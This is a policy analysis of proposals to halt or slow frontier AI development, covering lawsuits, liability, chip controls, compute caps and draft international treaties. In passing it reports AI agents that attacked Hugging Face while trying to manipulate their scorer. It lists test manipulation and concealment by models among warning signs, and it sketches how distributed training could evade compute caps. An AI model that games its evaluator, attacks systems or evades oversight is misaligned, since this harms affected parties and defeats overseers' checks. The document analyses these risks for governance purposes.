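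The plaintiffs will find it harder to get the order they want. The catastrophe has not happened, and an executive's guess about the risk does not prove that a particular model is dangerous. California judges can also decline to use this law to settle complicated questions of economic policy, and halting a major industry surely raises such questions. A narrower order, for example against deploying agents that break into other people's computers, seems much more likely than a freeze. Even a complete victory would not bind Chinese developers or anyone else outside the case. As of 13 November, no court had ruled and no defendant had filed a response.

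State attorneys general are in a stronger position, because they can usually enforce consumer law without showing that they lost anything themselves. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT. On 28 September the state asked the court to bar the company from developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, *Stop calling it safe*, 2026). Florida's lawyers pointed out that OpenAI's leaders had publicly supported slowing down and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast."

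The court had still not ruled six weeks later. But after Florida filed its request, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026). Florida's request cannot fully explain the pause, since OpenAI had already delayed some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, asking a court to forbid it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

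Litigation can also work against a stop, since a company could be sued for slowing down as well as for going too fast. A lawsuit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

### Liability and insurance

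Liability works more gradually, by changing what a developer expects to pay for taking risks. Ordinary negligence law requires victims to prove that the developer was careless, while strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm its model causes even if the developer was careful.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company would earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model three months early, without finishing its safety work. Releasing early would raise the chance of an accident causing $300 billion in damage from 1% to 3%. That adds $6 billion of expected harm, more than the company gains. Whether the company releases early depends on how much of that harm it expects to pay for.

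| Rule | Extra expected cost of rushing | Company's net gain from rushing |
|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $5 billion |
| Negligence, if victims can prove carelessness in a third of cases | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Strict liability, if the company can pay in full | $6 billion | −$1 billion |
| Strict liability, if the company has only $100 billion | $2 billion | $3 billion |
| Strict liability with compulsory insurance for the full $300 billion | $6 billion | −$1 billion |

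Strict liability deters the company only if it can afford the damages. Compulsory insurance fixes this, but only if the insurer notices the extra risk and charges for it. In comments published by LawAI (2025), Gabriel Weil and Mackenzie Arnold therefore describe insurance as a complement to clear liability rules, not a replacement for them.

For the largest risks, an insurance requirement could amount to a ban. The plaintiffs in San Francisco point out that Anthropic warned in its share offering documents that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If the law required full cover and nobody would sell it, a developer would have to stop. Legislators would more likely require cover only up to some limit, and others would again bear the losses above it.

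Criminal law can punish executives who would not personally pay the company's damages. It works best when breaking a safety rule is itself the offence, whether or not an accident follows. Suppose an executive stands to gain $50 million by rushing. If prosecutors can act only after an accident, and rushing adds one percentage point to the executive's chance of prison, rushing is worthwhile unless prison seems worse than losing $5 billion. If rushing is itself a crime with a 50% chance of conviction, prison only has to seem worse than losing $100 million to make rushing not worthwhile.

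### Public opinion

Polls suggest that many Americans want AI development to slow down. In July 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, and found that 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it.

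Both organisations want stricter rules for AI, and people can tell a pollster that they favour caution without giving anything up. Support might well fall if pollsters mentioned Chinese competition or delayed medical treatments. The polls are better evidence that a slowdown would be popular at first than that voters would accept its drawbacks for years.

### Data-centre votes and moratoria

Voters have gone further in opposing data centres. On 3 November 2026, 10 states had a total of 41 local ballot measures to restrict their construction, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Opponents won all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, while others banned only those using more than 25 megawatts.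 A Bowling Green State University poll in October found that 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on building new data centres.

These votes are weak evidence of opposition to superintelligence. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes them to anger over utility costs and pollution. A data centre that ran on cheap, clean power might satisfy many of these voters while still being used to train the models that supporters of a stop fear.

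A 25-megawatt limit keeps out the largest training sites, which can use hundreds of megawatts or more. But a company that one town turns away can try another, and Ohio already has more than 200 data centres in operation. A company short of power can also protect its training by using less to serve customers. If it planned to have 1,500 megawatts next year, with 600 for training and 900 for customers, and a town's refusal left it with 1,300, it could still use 600 for training and 700 for customers. Local refusals therefore mostly move frontier training or make it more expensive, and probably delay it by months at most.

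A statewide or national moratorium would be harder to avoid. Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect of Texas, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, as Ruddock reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). Sanders has called for a national one. A national moratorium lasting several years would slow the growth of American computing power. But companies could keep training in their existing data centres, put newer chips in them, or build abroad, where the American government would have less control over what they did.

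## Limiting the chips that training needs

A moratorium on new data centres would leave the existing ones running, so most detailed plans for halting development limit the chips themselves. Sastry, Heim and colleagues made an early case for this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that governments can detect, count and withhold computing power much more easily than data or algorithms, and that very few companies produce it. They also warned that badly designed controls could invade privacy, harm the economy and concentrate power.

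### From lithography machines to data centres

An advanced AI chip takes a year or longer to design, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the think tank IAPS. Nvidia designs most of these chips. A factory then prints the circuits onto thin discs of silicon using extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes these machines. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the processors. Probably only two or three of its plants can make most AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

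Other firms package the processors with the memory, build them into servers and ship them to data centres. Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to *Hyperscalers control most compute* by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI.

A government could act at any of these stages, but the effect on training would come at very different speeds.

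| Stage | What a government could do | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | Refuse export licences | After years, but long-lasting |
| Chip design | Require built-in safeguards | When the next generation of chips arrives |
| Processors and memory | Count every chip, or cap production | Within months |
| Sale and shipping | License each sale and record each transfer | Within months |
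| Data centres | Register the chips, restrict their use or order a shutdown | Immediate |

A chip stays useful for only a few years, but a country with its own chip factory can keep producing new ones for many years. MIRI's draft is therefore stricter about factory equipment than about chips. Members could usually sell chips to each other, but the United States and China would both have to approve any sale of equipment.

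A stop would probably need controls on both data centres and chip factories. Orders to data centres would end the current training runs, and checks at the factories would keep new chips away from unregistered buyers. Checking the factories is easier while there are so few of them. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, calls the concentration of the supply chain an asset that governments should preserve. But China is already building its own supply chain, so inspectors would eventually need access there too.

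### What a compute threshold permits

A compute threshold is a number of operations or chips above which a rule applies. It is a rough stand-in for danger, but a developer can calculate how much compute the training will take before it starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the model will be able to do.

MIRI's draft bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. The ban's threshold is a tenth of the one in the Sanders bill and a hundredth of the one in Hawley's. Between 50 and 100 models had passed MIRI's limit by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, so the draft would forbid companies to train new models on a scale that was already common. The limit is this low partly to leave a margin in case training methods improve. Officials could make exceptions for safe uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

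The draft also requires owners to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can perform almost 10¹⁵ operations a second, but it spends part of its time waiting for data. If each chip averages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 16 chips perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second and need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

| Chips | Time to reach 10²² | Time to reach 10²⁴ | Time to reach 10²⁶ |
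|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 320 | 22 hours | 3 months | 25 years |
| 32,000 | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 3 months |

MIRI's own estimate for 16 chips is two years, because MIRI assumes that the chips waste less time and use a less precise number format, which doubles their speed. A two-year wait would deter most people, but perhaps not a patient government.

A determined group could instead spread the work over several small clusters, a method called distributed training. Twenty unregistered clusters of 16 chips would cost about $10 million and could reach the cap in three months if they worked together perfectly. Slow connections between sites waste much of that capacity, but AI companies keep publishing ways to reduce the waste. The draft counts chips that work together on one task as a single cluster, so this scheme would be illegal, but someone would still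 have to discover it. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters and asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but admits that a skilled adversary might disguise that traffic.

### How better methods erode a cap

Algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability. If the requirement falls threefold every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁴ in about 4.2 years, and developers could then legally train a model with that capability under MIRI's cap.

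Nobody knows how fast algorithmic efficiency is improving. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at 3.5-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests it might be sixtyfold.

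| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 2-fold (low end of Epoch AI's range) | 6.6 years |
| 3-fold (*The Price of Progress*) | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI's best guess) | 2 years |
| 50-fold (high end of Epoch AI's range) | 14 months |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 13 months |

The estimates vary so much because developers often keep their training compute secret and because benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful. The estimates also combine gains from better algorithms with gains from better data. Developers can get better data through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a stronger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Distillation would remain possible during a stop because the stronger models would still exist.

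Chips also get cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power each year. Combined with a threefold annual improvement in algorithms, this cuts the cost of reaching a given capability almost fourfold a year.

However, a cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that erodes it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help large training runs more than small ones. One was the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. In one comparison, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who could train only small models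 would therefore benefit less from such advances. They might also make fewer advances themselves. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past ones took a great deal of compute to develop and test.

The evidence for this is limited. The largest experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used about 10¹⁸ operations, and the results for frontier models are extrapolations. Epoch AI also notes that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute. A cap would probably slow algorithmic progress but is unlikely to end it.

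### Falling caps and limits on research

One answer is to lower the cap as methods improve. If they improve threefold a year, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is below the level that MIRI's draft leaves unrestricted. The limit on unregistered clusters would also have to fall, from 16 chips to fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Governments would soon have to register powerful home computers. MIRI doubts that anyone could monitor these and thinks it would be wrong to try.

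The draft would therefore also forbid research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, work on distributed training that could evade the limits, and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. MIRI writes that restricting research is normally a bad idea but sees no alternative, partly because one invention can undermine the whole scheme. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed for training by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress.

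There are several good objections:

- **Freedom of speech.** Officials would decide which ideas people may study and publish. American law already treats some nuclear research as secret from the moment anyone produces it, but the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this is constitutional.
- **Unclear boundaries.** A cheaper way to train a medical model may also work for a general one, and safety researchers use many of the same methods as everyone else.
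- **Enforcement.** MIRI thinks that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, so governments could interview them and keep track of their jobs. This would be intrusive, and some might move to a country that refused to cooperate.
- **Automation.** Watching human researchers would achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

These objections matter more the longer the stop lasts. In six months, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 1.7 if progress is threefold a year and 3.2 if it is tenfold. A short pause could allow for that by starting with a lower cap. Barnett thinks some limits on research would be necessary for anything longer than a few months. If large advances require large experiments, a limit on chips would itself restrict some of that research, and the rules on research could be narrower.

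### Existing chips, longer thinking and open-weight models

Controls on new chips don't cover those already in use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million were running. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million, so a rule that covered only those three companies would probably miss at least three-quarters of the computing power in operation.

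Even a nearly complete register could miss too many chips. If governments accounted for 99.9% of the 20 million, the missing 20,000 could perform 10²⁴ operations in a day and a half if someone brought them together. MIRI expects inspectors to find sites with 100,000 chips easily and sites with 10,000 fairly easily. It is unsure about sites with 1,000, and thinks sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

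A training cap also does not limit how long people run a finished model. "Reasoning" models give better answers when they compute for longer, and a model that can do AI research could help invent its successor without any large training run. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. If running existing models for longer made them dangerous, governments would have to supervise everyday use as well as training. The register would help somewhat, since running a model at very large scale also takes a large cluster.

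A stop could prevent better models from being built, but it could not reduce AI capability below that of the best open-weight model already available. The weights of the largest such models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap disk, and no government can recall every copy. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but Barnett notes that a cluster of only a few can run it. MIRI's draft allows for this by limiting only the further training of existing models, to 10²³ operations. Owners of small clusters could still adapt them within that limit.

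A government that expects to want a stop later therefore has a strong reason to prevent the release of dangerous weights now. Keeping the weights private helps but doesn't completely solve the problem, because developers make many copies during training and have no reliable way to prove to a rival that they have deleted every one.

### Chip export controls

The United States already restricts exports at several stages of the chip supply chain, but its aim is to stay ahead of China. It has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, and BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, has also restricted exports of chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory.

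US chip export policy has changed often. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system, in January 2025, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the review of licences for certain chips bound for China from presumed refusal to case-by-case decisions. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers have enough supply.

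A stricter rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies anywhere in the world, as BIS had confirmed in May, but those companies could rent them in a third country. An exporter now also needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. It also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exports of some model weights.

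"Significant" means more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. At the speed assumed earlier, training on 760 H100s would exceed MIRI's cap in 38 days, so a Chinese company could stay below the American limit and still do training that the draft treaty forbids. The rule does not limit American companies.

Enforcement has been poor. In May 2025 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that smuggling does happen (*The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, 2026). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. It also points out that China records 75 times as much server trade coming from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan records shipping to China. Part of the gap is innocent, because the figures include ordinary servers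 and Taiwan counts only the first country a shipment goes to. But servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, which suggests they contained AI chips.

If each chip uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, 1.5 gigawatts would power a million of them. Those chips could handle about 30 three-month training runs at once, each using 10²⁶ operations. The estimate is rough, but a register that missed even a tenth as many chips would have a serious gap.

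Export controls could still help with a stop by giving governments experience of tracing chips and a way to withhold them from countries that refuse to join. Amodei credits the controls with much of the American lead and supports two bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH, to tighten them. But they also give China a strong reason to make its own chips, which would weaken American influence over the supply. MIRI's draft would use the same controls to encourage countries to join, since members could buy chips and non-members generally could not.

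### Safeguards built into chips

Chips could have built-in safeguards, such as a location check. In this check, a chip replies to a server in a known place, using a secret key that identifies the chip. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies to a server in Kuala Lumpur within 10 milliseconds must be less than 1,500 kilometres away and cannot be in Beijing.

Such checks could reveal smuggling and help keep a register accurate if owners cannot switch them off. They cannot show what a chip is computing, so a company could still train a forbidden model in a registered building. One safeguard against this would slow the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. Another would let officials disable chips remotely, but a remote switch would attract hackers, and few governments would want a rival to control one in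 their own data centres.

None of this technology is ready for a treaty. In its November 2025 draft, MIRI estimated that developing safeguards able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take another two to five years, though weaker ones might take only months. In August 2026 Barnett was still urging governments to require location checks in the next generation of chips, and wrote that chip-monitoring technology had to get beyond "prototypes and demonstrations". Adding safeguards to existing chips might take another one or two years, and governments would first have to find the chips. MIRI's draft therefore relies at first on inspectors inside the data centres, and requires owners to switch off any chips that the inspectors cannot adequately monitor.

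## Proposed agreements between governments

A country that bans large training runs at home cannot stop the same work abroad. In its draft agreement, MIRI estimated that if the United States had paused alone in 2025, the nearest Chinese company would have caught up in about six months. If only those two countries had paused, the next developer would probably have caught up in a couple of years. A longer stop needs the cooperation of every country that could train a frontier model.

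*America First*, an essay on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, argues that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow AI progress by itself. The United States may be able to do this for a few months without an international agreement, but a stop that outlasts its lead would need one.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at MIRI published the most detailed design in November 2025. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, at first with only the United States and China as members. The council could admit other states with significant power or influence over AI development, but MIRI wants to keep it small so that it can change the rules quickly.

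The limits on training, chips and research described in the previous section would keep AI from becoming capable enough to automate AI research. Inspectors would also check that developers used only known methods in the medium-sized training runs that need approval, since a new method would be a sign of forbidden research.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from If Anyone Builds It, came with a warning that its writers were "not well-versed in international law". That version relied on a central international authority to do most of the checking. The November draft leaves most of that work to the United States and China, which would use their own intelligence agencies, while an international technical body coordinates. Each power could then check for itself whether the other was complying, but smaller members would have to rely on the findings of two governments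 that might both have reasons to overlook violations.

The agreement has no end date. MIRI suggests lifting the restrictions once several conditions hold:

- Alignment researchers have solved problems successfully for years.
- Experts agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence.
- Governments have strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI.
- A globally monitored project is ready to continue development with due caution.

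Leaders could add their own conditions, for example on unemployment. All this might take decades. MIRI thinks even a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially, though it might not be enough.

People often reply that AI could do the alignment research itself, so a short pause would be enough. MIRI answers that early AGI systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that developers would first have to make those systems safe enough to trust with the research. Nobody has shown whether the plan would work. A government that expects it to succeed will think a decades-long halt gives up a great deal.

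Another worry is that governments would abuse their new powers to track chips and question researchers. MIRI accepts that they might, but thinks the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. This reply assumes that those people could control it, but MIRI expects that they could not. The danger of extinction is a much stronger reason to accept some surveillance than the danger of a private dictatorship.

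The draft also leaves the chips in place so that people can keep using current AI. A government that abandoned the agreement could resume frontier training almost immediately. If members dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, giving the others much longer to intervene. MIRI prefers to keep the benefits of existing AI and relies on inspections and a firm response to violations.

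MIRI acknowledges that governments don't yet have the political will for such agreements, and proposes starting with transparency and other confidence-building measures. But it warns against waiting, because once a model can largely automate AI research, governments will have to supervise the use of models as well as their training. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so models may soon reach that point.

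### *A Narrow Path* and the campaign for a treaty

The campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. In the plan's first phase, an international treaty would impose a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models, according to *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how such a treaty might fail. Independent national agencies would enforce the moratorium. In two later phases, governments would build stable international institutions and then develop advanced AI safely.

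The plan also bans certain kinds of AI, however much compute they need. Developers could not build systems that improve other AI systems, that can break out of their environment, or whose abilities they cannot predict and limit. Like the abilities that the Sanders bill would ban, these properties would be harder for officials to measure than compute.

A 20-year term is easy to understand, but it doesn't depend on how quickly researchers solve alignment. If they need eight years, people lose twelve years of benefits. If they need thirty, the moratorium expires ten years too early, and governments may prepare to race as the date approaches. Members could extend the term, as the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did in 1995, but each extension would need a new agreement. MIRI's conditions avoid this problem, but they require governments to join without knowing when the moratorium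 will end.

ControlAI is campaigning for a treaty that bans superintelligence. Miotti, who founded and runs the group, urged governments in September to act before another warning shot (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*). In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. This argument will persuade only governments that already take the risk seriously, so the campaign must first convince the others to take it seriously.

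ControlAI spends much of its time briefing legislators. By March 2026 it had met with 279 of them and with more than 90 US congressional offices, according to Miotti's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report*. More than 110 British lawmakers had joined its coalition. In Canada, members of several parties signed a statement asking their government to negotiate a "trust but verify" ban, according to AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI*.

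Britain and Canada cannot stop American or Chinese developers, but they can propose a treaty and be among its first members. They also have less to lose from a ban, because neither has a domestic developer that rivals the leaders. But a legislator risks little by signing a statement, so these numbers are weak evidence that either country would accept the burdens of a moratorium.

### *AI 2040: Plan A*

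Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors chose a different form. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a year-by-year scenario of what they think governments should do. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast, whereas this one is a recommendation, which they call the least bad plan they know of. The main steps are:

1. In 2027 Congress passes an AI transparency law and other modest reforms, but the race continues.
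2. In 2028 AI dominates the presidential election. The candidates debate whether to race China through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, or to make a deal.
3. The new president makes a deal with China. Both countries open up their AI research so that each can check on the other, and they ban runaway self-improvement.
4. Over the next decade, researchers work on alignment while governments spread the power that AI brings more widely and keep their choices reversible.
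5. In 2040 they build superintelligence. Without the deal, somebody would have built it in 2030.

Plan A would slow AI development more than stop it. It would still bring "economic growth roughly doubling every year", and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The plan would therefore offer little to someone who wants a pause mainly to protect jobs. Kokotajlo ranks jobs fourth among the problems it should solve, after loss of control, concentration of power and a third world war.

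Allowing legal AI development to continue would help enforcement by limiting what a secret project could gain. A secret project with 100,000 chips would gain little over legal developers that had far more chips and were still improving their models, but it might gain a decisive lead if governments had dismantled the chip industry. However, legal development would keep moving towards dangerous capabilities, so officials would have to recognise them in time.

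A president who took office in January 2029 would have about a year to conclude and verify a deal before the scenario's default date for superintelligence. Larsen's median estimate for that date is 2030, but Kokotajlo expects superintelligence sooner, in which case a deal in 2029 could come too late. In an August 2026 interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo regretted that nothing important happens in the scenario until the deal with China. He said that serious domestic rules should probably come first because they are easier to pass and would make a deal more likely.

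That admission supports the method, which the group calls "scenario scrutiny". Writing out a plan step by step exposes gaps that would be hard to see in a list of principles. But a scenario that assumes the government follows the advice is little evidence of whether it will. One reader in *AI 2040 Plan A thread* thought the piece too "out there" to persuade policymakers.

### A single international project

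Governments could also give one international project the sole right to develop advanced AI. The best-known version is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, which Miotti and two co-authors proposed in 2023. Its members would forbid all other advanced AI development and share the project's benefits fairly. Companies could still build narrow AI. *A Narrow Path* includes a similar joint laboratory in its second phase.

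A joint project without rivals could spend as long as it needed on each model. It would also give every member a reason to uphold the ban, because all of them would share in the results, including those too far behind to win a race.

But if the project is the only place where anyone builds advanced AI, whoever controls it could become extraordinarily powerful. Members could divide that control, for example by requiring several governments to approve each training run. They would then have to agree where to put the computers, who may work there and how to count votes. If the project later broke up, its researchers would take home the most advanced methods in the world, and the race would resume from a more dangerous point.

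The design also leaves alignment unsolved. MIRI objects to this and several other plans on the grounds that nobody, including international bodies, knows how to align superintelligence. Supporters can answer that a monopoly would be free to wait, but this is true only if members can verify that nobody else is building advanced AI. A single project therefore needs most of the same measures as a ban. It makes more sense as a way to resume development after a stop than as a substitute for a stop, and MIRI uses the idea in the first way.

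### A pact that starts with warning signs

Shlomit Wagman, who has worked on international rules against money laundering, would let development continue until agreed indicators show that it is becoming too dangerous. Wagman thinks the United States and China will not agree soon on surveillance, military uses or the values AI should serve, but that neither would benefit from losing control of it. The indicators could include:

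- rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does without human help
- increasingly sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests
- a sharp improvement in dangerous biological or hacking abilities
- an unusual rise in the use of chips
- methods that make it much harder for people to see what AI systems are doing

Developers would slow or pause particular kinds of work if evidence showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards. Wagman considers this more realistic than negotiating a permanent speed limit, because governments would give up nothing until the danger was visible.

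China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests a narrower trigger. If a model crossed a defined threshold above the state of the art, its developer's country would observe a "defensive catch-up period", during which others could prepare. The United States would start, and China would promise to do the same if one of its models pulled ahead. Anthropic's trigger for a coordinated pause would be AI that can meaningfully accelerate its own development, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

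MIRI would object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities, so the threshold should be low and take effect now. Even with a clear indicator, inspectors can detect a breach late. Suppose a pact limits the length of tasks that AI can complete, and that this length doubles every four months, as it recently has. If inspectors test every six months and the best model is just under the limit at one test, the best model at the next could be at almost three times the limit. Monthly tests would cut the overshoot to about 19%.

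Wagman proposes setting the triggers well before the capabilities appear and including practices, such as aggressive scaling, that inspectors can see without testing a model. This helps, but early indicators are also easier to dispute. A government that wanted to continue could attribute a rise in chip use to serving more customers. The pact would need a rule for settling such disputes within days, or a default that work stops until they are resolved.

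Several of the indicators have arguably appeared already. Amodei says that AI's contribution to AI research has sharply accelerated progress since about the summer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to manipulate their scorer. If governments negotiated this pact now, it might require them to slow or stop AI development on the day it took effect.

### From a ban on one use to a full pause

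Possible agreements between governments range from a ban on a single use of AI to a full pause, and they become harder as each side has to reveal and give up more. Governments could begin with something much smaller than a full pause. Amodei's first step is to put evaluators inside companies, followed by coordination among democracies and then global coordination, which he wants democratic governments to attempt "to the extent this is possible".

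**A ban on particular uses** of AI is the easiest kind of agreement because neither country has to stop building anything. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that a human, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* notes that the statement was brief and non-binding.

**Shared testing** requires more of governments, because each country must let outsiders examine its best models, or at least trust the other's results. The tests could reveal military abilities or commercial secrets, and a rival could learn from them what to aim for.

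**A speed limit** would delay developers and reduce their secrecy, since inspectors would have to see how they use their unreleased models. A developer that cheated on a 60-day wait would gain up to 60 days with each model.

A full pause gives a cheat the most to gain, because if everyone else stops for two years, a secret project can advance without competition for that time. Members therefore need much better evidence that nobody is training models, and they must go without the benefits of new ones during the pause.

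Starting with small agreements would give inspectors experience and let each government see whether the other keeps its word. But leaders might sign an easy agreement and treat the problem as solved. A promise about nuclear weapons, for example, would not slow recursive self-improvement. Small agreements help halt the building of AGI and superintelligence only if governments use them to prepare for larger ones.

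Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises the problem of enforcement, which applies to all but the simplest agreements. Amodei compares evaluators inside AI companies to bank supervisors, but supervisors are effective because a government can punish the bank. In an agreement between states, the members have to punish violations themselves.

Amodei's language about China may also make an agreement harder to reach. In a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a policy adviser argues that Beijing is unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against common threats, but concedes that the study did not look at leaders. Governments that distrust each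 other have reached arms control agreements before, so the wording is probably a smaller obstacle than the lack of verification.

### How the designs compare

| | MIRI's draft | *A Narrow Path* | Plan A | Single project (MAGIC) | Wagman's pact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is forbidden | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | The most powerful models and AI that improves AI | Runaway self-improvement | Advanced AI work outside the project | Nothing at first, then specified work once warning signs appear |
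| Who joins first | United States and China | States that adopt the rules at home | United States and China | The project's founding members | United States and China |
| Who inspects | Both powers, with a technical body | National agencies under a treaty | Each country checks the other | The members | Evaluators in companies, plus checks between states |
| What is still allowed | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI | Less powerful AI | Slower development | Narrow AI | All development until a warning sign appears |
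| What happens to violators | Sanctions, then disruption of the project | Action by national agencies | The other country may race again | Members enforce the ban | Costs high enough to make cheating a bad bet |
| How it ends | When alignment and other conditions are met | After 20 years, unless extended | With superintelligence in 2040 | No set end | When safeguards catch up |

### Two countries first, or everyone

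A deal between two countries is quicker to negotiate than a universal treaty. If a treaty needed all 193 members of the United Nations to join, and each independently had a 99% chance of joining, it would have a 14% chance of taking effect. A treaty that needs only the countries with many chips to join avoids most of this problem.

Speed could be very important in a crisis. *The Scramble*, a sketch of how a deal with China might come about, predicts that a president will have to make critical decisions quickly, without years to build a bureaucracy that understands the subject. Those first decisions might be hard to reverse. This is a good reason to have a draft ready and to begin with the two governments whose agreement matters most.

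*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) argues for a treaty that covers the whole world, since a ban in two countries would only move the race elsewhere. To move quickly and still cover the world, MIRI's draft would start with the United States and China and then add other countries. This depends on the two powers agreeing strongly enough to bring in everyone else, and other countries may resent rules that those two have written for them.

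### Whether to restrict research

Better methods would probably make a cap on training runs less effective long before a 20-year moratorium ended, so a cap without limits on research suits only a short pause.

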